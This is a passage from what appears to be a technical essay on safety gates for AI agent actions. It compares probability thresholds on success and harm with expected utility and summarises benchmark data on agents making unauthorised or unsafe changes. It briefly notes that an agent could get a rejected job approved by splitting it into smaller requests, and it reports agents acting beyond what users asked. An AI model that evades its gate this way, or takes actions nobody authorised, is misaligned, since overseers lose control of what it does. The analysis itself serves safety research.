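In every row, *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.2. The payment is better than the move by a wide margin at *q* = 0, but the move is better at *q* = 0.2.

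The payment loses money on average once *q* is above 0.15, the point at which about 19% of completed transfers have the wrong payee. Whether *q* gets that high depends on whether the bank catches mistakes. If the bank rejects transfers when the payee's name doesn't match the account number, picking the wrong payee usually makes the transfer fail, so *q* is close to zero and the payment is worth nearly 0.6. If the bank checks nothing, a transfer to the wrong payee goes through as easily as any other, and making the payment is slightly worse than leaving the invoice unpaid.

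The database move has negative expected utility only when *q* is below about 0.044. At that value, the old copy is lost in about 78% of failed moves and less than 6% of successful ones. This could happen if one fault, such as a full disk or a broken connection, ruins both copies. If the agent deletes the old copy only after testing the new one, the old copy is lost mostly when the move succeeds, and the expected utility is up to 0.7.

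The sign of *k* therefore determines which kind of dependence produces misapprovals. If *k* is negative, as in the payment, they occur when harm comes mainly with success, and if it is positive, as in the move, they occur when harm comes mainly with failure.

The same weakness in an agent can therefore make one job safer and the other more dangerous. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will often both fail and do harm. This lowers *q*, which is good for the payment and bad for the move. An agent that gets its work done by ignoring a safeguard will often both succeed and do harm, which has the opposite effect. Tests can show which pattern is more common if they record, for each run, whether the agent succeeded and whether it did harm.

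### How many approved actions depend on the overlap

The point (0.8, 0.2) is not an isolated case. For the payment, expected utility is positive at every possible overlap in about 70% of the area that the threshold rule approves. In about 27%, its sign depends on *q*, and in the remaining 3% it is negative at every possible overlap. For the database move, the sign depends on *q* in about 13% of the area and is positive at every overlap in the rest. These are shares of area, so they would equal shares of actions only if proposals were spread evenly over the area.

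The 3% of payments that have negative expected utility at every overlap between success and harm occur where success is most likely. At *s* = 0.75 and *h* = 0.25, a payment's expected utility can be as high as +0.5, because all the wrong payees may be on transfers that fail. At *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.25, no transfer fails, so every wrong payee gets the money and the expected utility is exactly 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25. Making the agent better at getting transfers through, without making it better at picking the payee, can therefore turn a good action into a bad one, and a minimum on *s* does not prevent this.

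### Correlation aversion

In *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, the economists Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006) define the preference behind *k* with a pair of 50-50 lotteries. The first gives a person either a loss of wealth or a loss of health. The second gives them either no loss or both losses. A person who always prefers the first lottery is *correlation averse*, and one who always prefers the second is *correlation loving*.

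To apply this to an agent, count failure as one loss and harm as the other. Exactly one loss means either harmless failure or harmful success. No loss or both losses means either harmless success or harmful failure. These are the two sides of the coin-toss question again, and the condition for preferring exactly one loss is

½ · [u(harmless failure) + u(harmful success)] ≥ ½ · [u(harmless success) + u(harmful failure)],

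which is the same as *k* ≥ 0. The company moving its database is correlation averse: exactly one loss is worth 0.25 on average, and the other lottery is worth −2. For the payment, exactly one loss is worth −2 and the other lottery is worth 0, so the preference runs the other way.

A correlation-averse person dislikes correlation between two losses, or equally between two good things. When an agent acts, the two losses are failure and harm. Despite the name, a correlation-averse user therefore wants success and harm to go together, because harm is then less likely to come on top of a failure.

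Eeckhoudt and colleagues trace the idea to de Finetti in 1952 and credit Richard with bringing it into economics in 1975, under another name. Richard's *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* presents it as a kind of risk aversion that arises only with more than one attribute, and shows that additive utility functions don't have it. This agrees with the result for *k* = 0. A person with additive utility may strongly dislike both harm and failure, but doesn't care whether they occur together or separately.

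*Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science* (Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Rey, 2010) describes correlation aversion as a dislike of changes that raise the correlation between two attributes, and relates it to hedging, which means combining investments that tend to do well at different times. For an agent, the smallest such change moves a little probability from harmful success and harmless failure to harmless success and harmful failure. This lowers *q* but leaves *s* and *h* the same. If *q* falls by 0.01, expected utility changes by −0.01*k*, a loss of 0.045 for the database move and a gain of 0.04 for the payment.

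The payment doesn't quite fit the economists' definition, because Eeckhoudt and colleagues assume that more of each good thing is always better, whereas a transfer to the wrong payee is worse if it succeeds. The inequality still gives the right sign, since the expected-utility formula doesn't depend on that assumption. *k* can also be negative when success is always better than failure. If the team could recover most of the money, so that a harmful success was worth −0.9, success would be slightly better than failure even with the wrong payee, and *k* would be −0.9.

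Eeckhoudt and colleagues give reasons for either sign of *k* and decline to say that people ought to be correlation averse. Someone in poor health might value money less, because they can't enjoy it, or more, because it pays for care. The data they cite are also mixed. Viscusi and Evans found evidence in data on workplace injuries that people valued extra money more when healthy, which is inconsistent with correlation aversion. When they restricted the analysis to minor injuries, they almost always found the opposite sign.

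If the sign can change with the severity of an injury, a team shouldn't expect one sign to fit everything its agent does. The sign may change with the size of the harm even within one job. A payment that is a few cents too high hardly matters if it goes through, but if it fails, someone has to redo it. The same payment sent to a stranger is far worse if it goes through than if it fails.

The overlap also matters to someone considering only one of the risks. In *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, Xie, Wu and Zou (2026) examine when a person who dislikes a main risk by itself, such as a financial loss, will still dislike it alongside a background risk, such as ill health. If the risks don't affect the person's tastes, additive utility is enough to ensure this, whatever the correlation between the risks. Without additive utility, the answer can depend on how the risks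 are related and on how the two attributes, such as wealth and health, interact. A team makes a similar assumption about additivity when one person sets the ceiling for harm and another sets the floor for success, each without regard to the other.

### Can the cut-offs rule out every losing action?

If a team can't estimate *q* but wants a floor and a ceiling that never let a losing action through, it can set them by assuming the worst possible overlap.

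If *k* is negative, the worst overlap is the largest one. As long as the floor is at least as high as the ceiling, every approved action has a chance of harm no greater than its chance of success, so the largest overlap is *h* and every harm comes with a success. Expected utility is then

u(harmless failure) + s · [u(harmless success) − u(harmless failure)] − h · [u(harmless success) − u(harmful success)].

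If *k* is positive, the worst overlap is the smallest one. When *s* + *h* is at most 1, this is zero, so every harm comes with a failure and expected utility is

u(harmless failure) + s · [u(harmless success) − u(harmless failure)] − h · [u(harmless failure) − u(harmful failure)].

Each expression rises with *s* and falls with *h*, so within the approved rectangle it is lowest at the corner where *s* equals the floor *F* and *h* equals the ceiling *C*. If that lowest value is zero or more, the threshold rule can't produce a misapproval. If it is negative, an action at the corner with the worst overlap is a misapproval, so the test is exact. When *s* + *h* exceeds 1, the smallest possible overlap is *s* + *h* − 1 instead of zero, but the corner is still the lowest point for a positive *k*.

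The test requires three things:

- harmless success is the best of the four outcomes;
- after a failure, harm is worse than no harm;
- the floor is at least as high as the ceiling.

It is hard to think of a realistic task that violates either of the conditions on the outcomes. The condition on the cut-offs matters only when *k* is negative. Suppose a team gave the payment a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.3. The worst expected utility at the corner would be −0.6. Testing only the corner would miss that an action with *s* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.3 would also pass, and would be worth −1.2 if all of its successes were harmful.

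The two expressions differ only in the loss from harm, and the one to use is always the one with the larger loss. So there is a short version of the test. Let *L* be the loss from harm after a success or after a failure, whichever is greater, and put harmless success at 1 and harmless failure at 0, level with not acting. A ceiling of

C ≤ F / L

then rules out every misapproval. When harm costs 9 in both cases, this gives the ceiling of *F*/9 that was correct with no interaction. The team needs only the larger loss and doesn't have to know anything about *q*.

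For the payment, the larger loss is 5, the drop from +1 to −4. With a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.25, the worst expected utility is at the corner, where it equals 0.75 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5. If the team keeps the same floor, it has to lower the ceiling to 0.15 to raise this value to zero and remove every misapproval. The database move gives the same results because its larger loss is also 5, the drop from 0 to −5.

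### What a safe ceiling costs

With a ceiling of 0.15, the threshold rule rejects the payment at (0.8, 0.2). If the bank rejects every transfer to a wrong payee, that payment is worth +0.6, more than half the value of a perfect job. The team avoids a possible loss of 0.2 but gives up a possible gain of 0.6. No pair of cut-offs can avoid both errors here, because any pair that approves (0.8, 0.2) approves it for every overlap, including *q* = 0.2, where the payment makes a loss.

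The team has more choice with the database move, where it can keep the ceiling on harm at 0.25 and raise the floor on success to 0.85. At the new corner, *s* + *h* is 1.1, so the probability of both success and harm is at least 0.1. At that minimum, the chances are 0.75 for harmless success, 0.1 for harmful success and 0.15 for harmful failure, and the expected utility is 0.75 + 0.05 − 0.75 = 0.05. With a floor of 10/11, or about 0.91, the move doesn't need a ceiling on harm, because it would be worth making even if the old copy were certain to be lost. The payment, by contrast, needs a ceiling of 0.2 or lower even when success is certain.

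These cut-offs are more cautious than expected-utility theory requires. Expected utility is linear in *q*, so a team that is unsure about the overlap for a single action needs only the average overlap. If every overlap from 0 to 0.2 seems equally likely, the average is 0.1, the payment is worth +0.2 and the move is worth +0.25, so the expected-utility rule approves both. Planning for the worst overlap makes more sense for a team that has no idea how likely the different overlaps are, or that suspects a systematic fault in its agent is pushing *q* in the bad direction.

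Partial knowledge of the overlap also helps, but how much depends on the job. Suppose the team knows that a wrong payee never makes a transfer more likely to go through. Independence is then the worst case, and the expected utility at the corner of the original rectangle is 0.75 − 0.25 − 4 × 0.1875 = −0.25, up from −0.5 but still negative. The ceiling can rise only from 0.15 to about 0.19. For the database move, independence is again the worst case if the team knows that losing the old copy is no more likely after a failed move than after a successful one. The expected utility at the corner is then about +0.34, so the original floor of 0.75 and ceiling of 0.25 exclude every action with negative expected utility.

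## Does the threshold rule stay consistent when new information arrives or actions are repeated?

The threshold rule can be inconsistent even when every estimate is correct. This can happen when the estimates change just before the gate decides, for instance after the agent does a dry run of a deletion script, or when the gate judges many actions in one job.

### A free test that makes the result worse

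Operations researchers have used probability limits since the 1950s in a method called chance-constrained programming. The planner picks the plan that does best on some measure, such as profit, among those that keep the probability of a bad event under a cap. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method for planning over time, with decision rules that apply in sequence. The threshold rule is similar but simpler, with two plans to choose from (act or don't) and two limits.

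Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example in which information has negative value for such a planner. A case with one action shows how that can happen. Suppose the action is certain to succeed and is worth +1 without harm and −2 with harm, and the ceiling on the probability of harm, *h*, is 0.1. At *h* = 0.08 the action passes, with an expected utility of 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 2 = 0.76. Now suppose the team first runs a free test, which has a 60% chance of showing *h* = 0 and a 40% chance of showing *h* = 0.2. The average is 0.08, the same as the probability before the test.

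| | Chance | *h* | EU of acting | Threshold rule | Expected-utility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.08 | 0.76 | approves | approves |
| Good result | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | approves | approves |
| Bad result | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | rejects | approves |

After the bad result, the threshold rule rejects an action worth 0.4. The team therefore gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, down from 0.76. A team that must keep this ceiling would do better to refuse the test, even though it is free and accurate.

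The ceiling is too strict for these utilities. Elkan's formula gives a ceiling of 1/3, with which the team would approve after either result and lose nothing. A ceiling that is too loose can also make new information reduce expected utility. With a ceiling of 0.5, the team rejects the action at *h* = 0.6. If a test then shows *h* to be 0.45 or 0.75, with equal chances, the team approves at 0.45, where the expected utility is −0.35, and the average expected utility falls from 0 to about −0.18.

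Information about success can also make the rule's results worse. In the earlier example where harm subtracts 9, with a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.1, an action at (0.85, 0.01) passes and is worth 0.76. Suppose a test will show whether *s* is 1 or 0.7, each equally likely. The rule approves the action in the first case, where it is worth 0.91, but rejects it in the second, where it is worth 0.61, so the average drops to 0.455.

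Any misrejection can become the bad result of such a test. Suppose a test has a small chance of showing that the proposal is the wrongly rejected action, and a large chance of showing that it lies well inside both cut-offs. The averaged probabilities pass before the test, but after the unlucky result the team rejects an action worth taking. A misapproval works the same way in reverse, as in the example with the loose ceiling. A floor and a ceiling that each rule something out cannot match a sloping line, so for every such pair some free test lowers expected utility.

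### Why the expected-utility rule can't lose this way

A team that maximises expected utility can always ignore the result. If it approves whatever the test shows, it gets the same average as before. If it picks the better option after each result instead, it does at least as well each time, and so at least as well on average. With *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the chances of the results,

Σ pᵢ · max(EUᵢ, 0) ≥ max(Σ pᵢ · EUᵢ, 0).

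In the worked case both sides are 0.76, so the test neither raises nor lowers expected utility. If a test showed for certain whether the action would cause harm, the team could skip the harmful 8% of cases and get an expected utility of 0.92.

A graph of each rule's expected utility against *h* shows why. Under the expected-utility rule, the line falls from 1 to 0 at *h* = 1/3 and then stays flat. It bends only upward, so an average of two points on it is never below the graph. Under the threshold rule, the same line falls to 0.7 at *h* = 0.1, then drops straight to zero. A test whose possible results put *h* on both sides of that drop can therefore lower the average expected utility. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) finds a similar drop in a different setting, where failure is permanent and nothing after it has any value. There too, full transparency is not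 the best policy, because it is better to keep beliefs away from the point where the drop occurs.

A theorem of David Blackwell's extends the guarantee to noisy signals. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) restates the theorem as saying that garbling what a single rational player sees can't raise the highest expected utility that player can achieve. The result doesn't carry over to games with several players, where information can have negative value. LaValle (1980), in *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions*, adds that acquiring information in public may change the decision-maker's prior probabilities, possibly enough to give the information negative value.

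The guarantee that free information is safe also requires one definite probability for each event. *When Ignorance is Bliss* describes an event whose probability is known but whose connection with a signal is unknown. Whatever the signal shows, every probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent with the evidence. When the original probability was close to 0 or 1, ignoring the signal does much better than using it. A team that doesn't know how much success and harm overlap, and plans for the worst possible overlap, therefore can't assume that free information is safe.

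### The argument over Blau's dilemma

In Blau's example, the expected value of sample information, which is what a limited test adds on average, was negative. The expected value of perfect information was even lower, although *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (Avriel and Williams, 1970) describes it as an upper bound on what any survey could be worth.

This ordering can arise when the score ignores harm, so that harm counts only through the ceiling. Suppose a sure success scores 1 with or without harm, *h* is 0.08 and the ceiling is 0.1. Without a test, the score is 1. A test with a 96% chance of showing *h* = 0.05 and a 4% chance of showing *h* = 0.8 lowers it to 0.96. Perfect information lowers it to 0.92, because the rule then rejects every action that would do harm. But most people would be glad to give up those successes, and the score drops only because it ignores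 harm. The first case is harder to dismiss because its utilities include harm.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, addressed both parts of the dilemma and complained that Blau had hinted at wider objections to chance constraints without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) made a broader criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner can repair a bad result later at a cost. They stressed the difference between mathematical and economic equivalence, found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method seriously deficient for modelling.

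In the worked case, when success is certain, a ceiling of 0.1 produces the same decisions as an expected-utility rule that values harmful success at −9. If −9 is the team's true value for that outcome, the action at *h* = 0.08 is worth 0.2 and the bad branch is worth −1, so the free test raises the average from 0.2 to 0.6 and there is no paradox. If the true value is −2, the ceiling still produces the same decisions, but the test lowers the average by 0.16. A defender of the ceiling can therefore say that it already expresses how bad the harm is. That defence works for a single cut-off, though the team still has to check that −9 is right. It doesn't work for a floor and a ceiling together, because no utilities reproduce the decisions of that pair.

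Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, countered that their critics had wrongly analysed a very simple, artificial example. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that this was a side issue and did not affect their own conclusions.

A second exchange concerned whether a utility function could fix the problem. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, let the planner learn about an unknown parameter from a random sample, worked out the value of the sample for recourse models, and obtained similar results for chance-constrained ones. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that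 Jagannathan had replaced the chance-constrained problem with a different one by introducing a utility function. The new problem avoids the difficulty with information, but that doesn't refute Blau's example about the old one. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), replied with a counterexample and said that LaValle had relied on a misstated result about whether the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the dispute and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

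In these notes, the two sides never agreed on whether the anomaly counts against probability caps themselves or only against a particular way of translating them into decision theory. For a gate on an agent's actions, LaValle's point seems stronger, because the floor and the ceiling are the actual rule. Showing that a different rule handles information well does not help a team that uses them.

### Does the cap apply to the plan or to each decision?

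The team can keep the ceiling and avoid the loss by applying the ceiling once, to the whole plan, before the test. The plan "approve whatever the test shows" has a probability of harm of 0.08, which is under the ceiling, so the team may adopt it and keep its 0.76. But after a bad result the team has to go ahead at *h* = 0.2, twice the ceiling, on the grounds that the result might have been good, and few people who set a ceiling of 0.1 would be comfortable doing that.

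Anyone who applies the ceiling again at that point will abandon the plan. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) studies this conflict for chance constraints and for limits on expected values. Later decisions agree with the original plan if the planner carries forward the full probability distribution that the plan implied, not just the state that occurred. A gate that receives only one action and its latest estimates doesn't have that distribution.

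### One hundred small risks

Suppose an agent takes 100 independent steps, each with a 0.01 chance of harm, and the ceiling is 0.01. Every step passes, but the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the chance of harm across the whole job under 0.01, the ceiling on each step would have to be about 0.0001.

The 63% figure assumes that the steps cause harm independently of one another. If a shared fault makes either all the steps harmful or none of them, the chance of some harm is 1%. If at most one step can go wrong in any run, it is 100%. The expected number of harms is one in all three cases, and the expected-utility rule uses that number when each harm subtracts the same amount. With the utilities from the free test (+1 and −2), each step is worth 0.97 and the job is worth 97, so a 63% chance of some harm is no reason to stop. If each harm subtracted 200,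 each step would be worth −1 and the job −100. In both examples, the rule reaches the same decision for the whole job as for each step.

The threshold rule can give different verdicts on the same work depending on how it is divided. A deletion job with two independent halves, each with a probability of harm *h* = 0.01, has a 0.0199 chance of harm overall. It fails a ceiling of 0.01 if submitted whole but passes if submitted in two batches. Splitting can also get a job past the floor on success. Five stages that each succeed with probability 0.95 clear a floor of 0.8, but a job that needs all five succeeds only 77% of the time. A user in a hurry, or an agent that has learned which requests pass, can therefore get a rejected job approved by splitting it.

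A running total fixes this problem. The probability of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate probabilities, even if the steps depend on each other. If the gate adds up *h* over the job and stops when the sum reaches the cap, the job stays within the cap and splitting it gains nothing. The team must still decide where one job ends and the next begins. Early steps can also use up the allowance, even if they are barely worth taking.

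### Dividing outcomes

Philosophers have found a similar weakness in the idea that one may ignore very improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Both ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing 100 people, so he may not fire. Doris's missile has the same chance of going astray, but it would then hit one of two buildings, killing 99 people in one or 101 in the other. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and fires. By dividing the outcomes finely enough, one could ignore a risk of any size.

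The basic threshold rule avoids this version of the problem because it adds up all the ways of doing harm before comparing the total with *C*. A team loses that protection if it sets a separate ceiling for each kind of harm. With separate ceilings of 0.01 for lost files, leaked data and misdirected payments, an action can pass with a total chance of harm of 0.03. Barrington also objects that someone who ignores risks below a threshold is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. This objection applies even to the basic rule, which with a ceiling of 0.01 treats *h* = 0.009 and *h* = 0.0001 the same.

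There is still a case for ignoring small risks. Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to order a nuclear strike unless you give him your wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it and several billion people would die, the expected loss is several lives, so handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. A simple remedy is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some cutoff and recalculate with the rest. Smith says this solves the wallet case but runs into what he calls the disjunction problem and the lottery problem. He proposes a measure of risk that isn't a probability.

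Barrington's own proposal applies a cut-off to expected "duty value" instead of probability. It assigns each outcome a duty value, rules out acts whose expected duty value is too low, and maximises expected value among the rest. Because an expectation is a weighted sum over outcomes, splitting one 0.004 risk into two 0.002 risks doesn't change it, as long as the average duty value stays the same. An equivalent gate for an agent would reject actions whose expected harm exceeds a limit, then compare the expected utilities of those that remain.

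### A limit for each answer and a limit for the whole deployment

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the difference between one step and many into their design. Their paper, led by researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, describes a model that only estimates probabilities, with a guardrail that decides whether to release each answer. Like earlier guardrails that act on a predicted probability of harm, it has a cut-off. But the cut-off applies to the harm that releasing the answer would add, compared with withholding it. If *h*₁ is the probability of a specified harm after release and *h*₀ the probability after withholding, the guardrail computes

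ln[h₁ / (1 − h₁)] − ln[h₀ / (1 − h₀)]

and withholds the answer if this rise in log-odds reaches a limit, α.

Comparing an action with doing nothing matters when doing nothing is also risky. Suppose an agent proposes to patch a server. The patch has a 12% chance of causing an outage, and an unpatched server has a 30% chance of one. An absolute ceiling of 10% blocks the patch, while a limit on added harm allows it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. They add that an agent's designer has to supply a cautious default action.

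Added risk affects log-odds and expected utility differently. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by 0.69, while going from 20% to 20.1% raises them by about 0.006. Both changes add the same expected loss, 0.001 times the size of the harm. A limit on the increase in log-odds is therefore far stricter where harm is otherwise rare. The limit also leaves out the answer's benefit, so the guardrail caps added risk without requiring a minimum benefit.

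The second limit, *A*_safe, caps how much running the guarded system for the entire deployment may raise the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that always abstains. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by this limit, not by α, and point out that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable total. With α at 0.1, for example, 100 releases that each raise the log-odds by 0.05 would all pass. If the rises add, a 0.1% chance of harm becomes about 13%. The designer has to establish whether they do add in the system in question. For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest that one could then divide the total among the releases in advance or keep a running budget. They leave open whether the budget should restart with each episode.

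### What step-by-step expected utility misses

Expected utility gives consistent verdicts on a job and its steps only if the job's value is the sum of the steps' values. Suppose an agent tidies two servers that each hold a backup of the same archive. Tidying a server is worth 0.05 and has a 1% chance of destroying its backup. Losing one backup has a utility of −1, because the other remains, and losing both has a utility of −100. Each step alone is worth 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so a gate that evaluates steps separately approves both. If the losses are independent, the whole job is worth about 0.07. If there is instead a 1% chance that one faulty script destroys both backups, the job is worth 0.1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.9.

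The problem is again an overlap, this time between two harms. If the first loss were reported to the gate in time, the gate could detect the problem and leave the second server alone. The job would then be worth about 0.09 even with the faulty script.

Judging each step by its immediate value can also block a good plan. Copying a database to a new server may be worth −1 by itself, since it takes time and changes nothing for the user, but +5 once the agent switches to the new server. A gate that scores only the copy rejects it, so the agent never makes the switch.

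Harms that end the run have the opposite effect and make an early step look better than it is. Suppose each of 100 steps carries a 1% chance of a harm that yields no utility and stops the agent for good. The first step is worth 0.5 if it goes well, and the others are worth 1 each. Judged alone, the first step has an expected utility of 0.495 and would clearly be approved. But the 99 steps after it have a total expected utility of about 62.4, and a 1% chance of losing them reduces that by 0.62. This is more than the first step adds, so the agent should skip it. To account for this, the gate has to add the expected value of everything that can still follow to each step's own value.

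## How often do success and harm occur together in tests of AI agents?

Researchers can estimate *s*, *h* and the overlap *q* by running agents on hundreds of benchmark tasks and counting all four outcomes, although they can't observe *q* in a single action. If success and harm were independent, *q* would equal *sh*. Harm is more likely when the agent fails if *q* is below *sh*, and more likely when it succeeds if *q* is above *sh*.

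Measuring how often success and harm occur together requires counting both in the same runs. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated email, chat, calendars and documents, but measured success on 20 tasks and unsafe actions on 24 different ones. With full instructions, the agents succeeded 39% to 64% of the time and acted unsafely 7% to 33% of the time, but those two figures are not enough to calculate *q*. Several other benchmarks from 2026 count both outcomes in the same runs.

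### Email, calendars and tickets

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 office tasks in simulated email, calendar and ticket software. The requests are innocent, but each task contains a trap, such as two emails with the same subject or a linked record the user didn't mention. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in all. A program replays the changes the agent made and checks whether the result meets the goal. Separately, it counts any change the user didn't authorise as harm, except marking a handled email as read.

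In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models also commented on a linked internal ticket without being asked. A run that does both is a harmful success, although the harm is mild.

Over all the runs, the agents met the goal 89.2% of the time, made an unauthorised change 15.2% of the time, and did both 11.4% of the time. If success and harm were independent, both would occur in 13.6% of runs (the product *sh*), so harm was somewhat more common in runs that failed. But these totals are misleading because 45 of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. On those, the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal state to check, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Every harmful run on an ambiguous task therefore counts as a harmful success, and such runs make up 192 of the 252 that did both.

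The other 156 tasks have real goals, and the published counts give all four outcomes:

| | Unauthorised change | No unauthorised change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal met | 60 | 1,417 | 1,477 |
| Goal not met | 85 | 154 | 239 |
| Total | 145 | 1,571 | 1,716 |

Here *s* is 0.861, *h* is 0.084 and *q* is 0.035, about half the 0.073 expected if success and harm were independent. Agents did harm in 4.1% of their successes and 36% of their failures. The correlation between success and harm is about −0.39, almost the same as in the invented clean-up example.

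At these rates, assuming independence would noticeably distort the expected utility. For the supplier payment described earlier, it would give 0.49 instead of the 0.64 calculated from the measured overlap. For the database move, it would give 0.77 instead of 0.60.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested an instruction to stop and ask before any external change or any change to something the user hadn't named. On 115 of the tasks, the instruction cut GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its goal rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. In the earlier example, harm subtracts 9, the floor for success is 0.8 and the ceiling for harm is 0.1. With those values, the original agent exceeds the ceiling and has an expected utility of −0.69, so both rules reject it. The more cautious agent has an expected utility of +0.32 but misses the floor by less than a percentage point,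 so the threshold rule rejects it while the expected-utility rule approves it.

### Websites, phones and household chores

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, testing 13 agents on 1,312 tasks in four settings: working websites, Android phones, planning chores for a simulated household robot, and controlling a simulated robot arm. Each began as an ordinary task, to which GPT-5 added a risk, such as a chance to leak private data. A run is successful if it carries out the original instruction, and harmful if it triggers one of the predefined risks. Fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge together determine both.

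The success and harm rates in this table come from adding up the published shares of the four outcomes:

| Agent and setting | *s* | *h* | *sh* | *q* | Harm among successes | Harm among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 0.246 | 0.749 | 0.184 | 0.149 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5, phones | 0.240 | 0.320 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, phones | 0.267 | 0.208 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 28% | 18% |
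| GPT-5, planning chores | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.458 | 0.410 | 62% | 84% |
| RoboBrain2.0, planning chores | 0.553 | 0.640 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 64% | 64% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 0.569 | 0.470 | 0.267 | 0.217 | 38% | 59% |

For 11 of the 13 agents, *q* is below *sh*. For RoboBrain2.0, a model built for robots, success and harm are almost exactly independent. GPT-4-1106-Preview, a language model from 2023, is the only agent whose harm tends to occur with success, and the evidence for this is weak. Its percentages are consistent with 120 runs, including nine harmful successes. If success and harm were independent, we would expect six or seven.

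Harmful successes can be common even when harm is less likely in successful runs than in failed ones. This was the case when GPT-5 planned chores, where 41% of all runs were harmful successes, because it succeeded in about two-thirds of runs and did harm in about two-thirds. A team that wants to know how often a finished job will have done damage needs *q*/*s*, which is 62% here. Comparing *q* with *sh* only shows whether assuming independence would overestimate or underestimate *q*.

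### Robots that knock things over

Robot benchmarks mostly test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety clauses to two existing simulated benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one set in kitchens, without changing the tasks or the definition of success. A run is unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on something with more than 200 newtons of force, moves an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees, or hits itself. A clause applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle that it has to slide into a wine rack.

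They evaluated 24 models, three of them on both benchmarks. For all 27 model-benchmark combinations, *q* is below *sh*. Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke a clause. Still, 3,324 successes were unsafe, about twice the number of unsafe failures, because most runs succeeded.

Failure and harm were less closely linked in the kitchen tasks than in the tabletop tasks. The published rates imply that 56% of failures and 19% of successes were unsafe on the tabletop, compared with 58% of failures and 46% of successes in the kitchens. Kitchen runs supplied about two-thirds of the pooled failures but only a ninth of the pooled successes. The large gap in the pooled figures therefore describes the tabletop tasks well but overstates the link between failure and harm in the kitchens.

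Results from a small trial on a real robot arm are consistent with this. In 40 attempts at putting groceries in a box, the arm succeeded 26 times, but in 4 of those it dropped the item or let it slip on the way. Of the 14 failures, between 4 and 6 were unsafe. The trial is too small to show much more, and one of the researchers labelled all the attempts from video.

### Both rules applied to one table

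In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report all four outcomes for four robot models. They built 66 simulated scenes with hazards such as hot cookware, table edges and fragile objects, and ran 50 episodes for each combination of model, task and setting. An episode counts as harmful if the robot crosses any hard safety limit.

| Model | Harmless success | Harmful success | Harmless failure | Harmful failure |
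|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| RDT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| DP | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ACT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

For OpenVLA-oft, *s* is 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48 and *h* is 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21. Their product is 0.101, but the measured overlap is 0.06. For each of the other three models, the measured overlap is also about 0.04 below the product.

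Now suppose that a household has to decide whether to let one of these robots do such a task, and treats the benchmark rates as the probabilities for the next attempt. A harmless success is worth 1 and a harmless failure 0, the same as not using the robot. A success with some damage is still worth 0.5. A failure with damage is worth −1.5, since the household has to repair the damage and then do the job itself. These utilities are illustrative. They make the interaction term *k* equal to 0.5 + 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 1, so

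EU = s − 1.5h + q.

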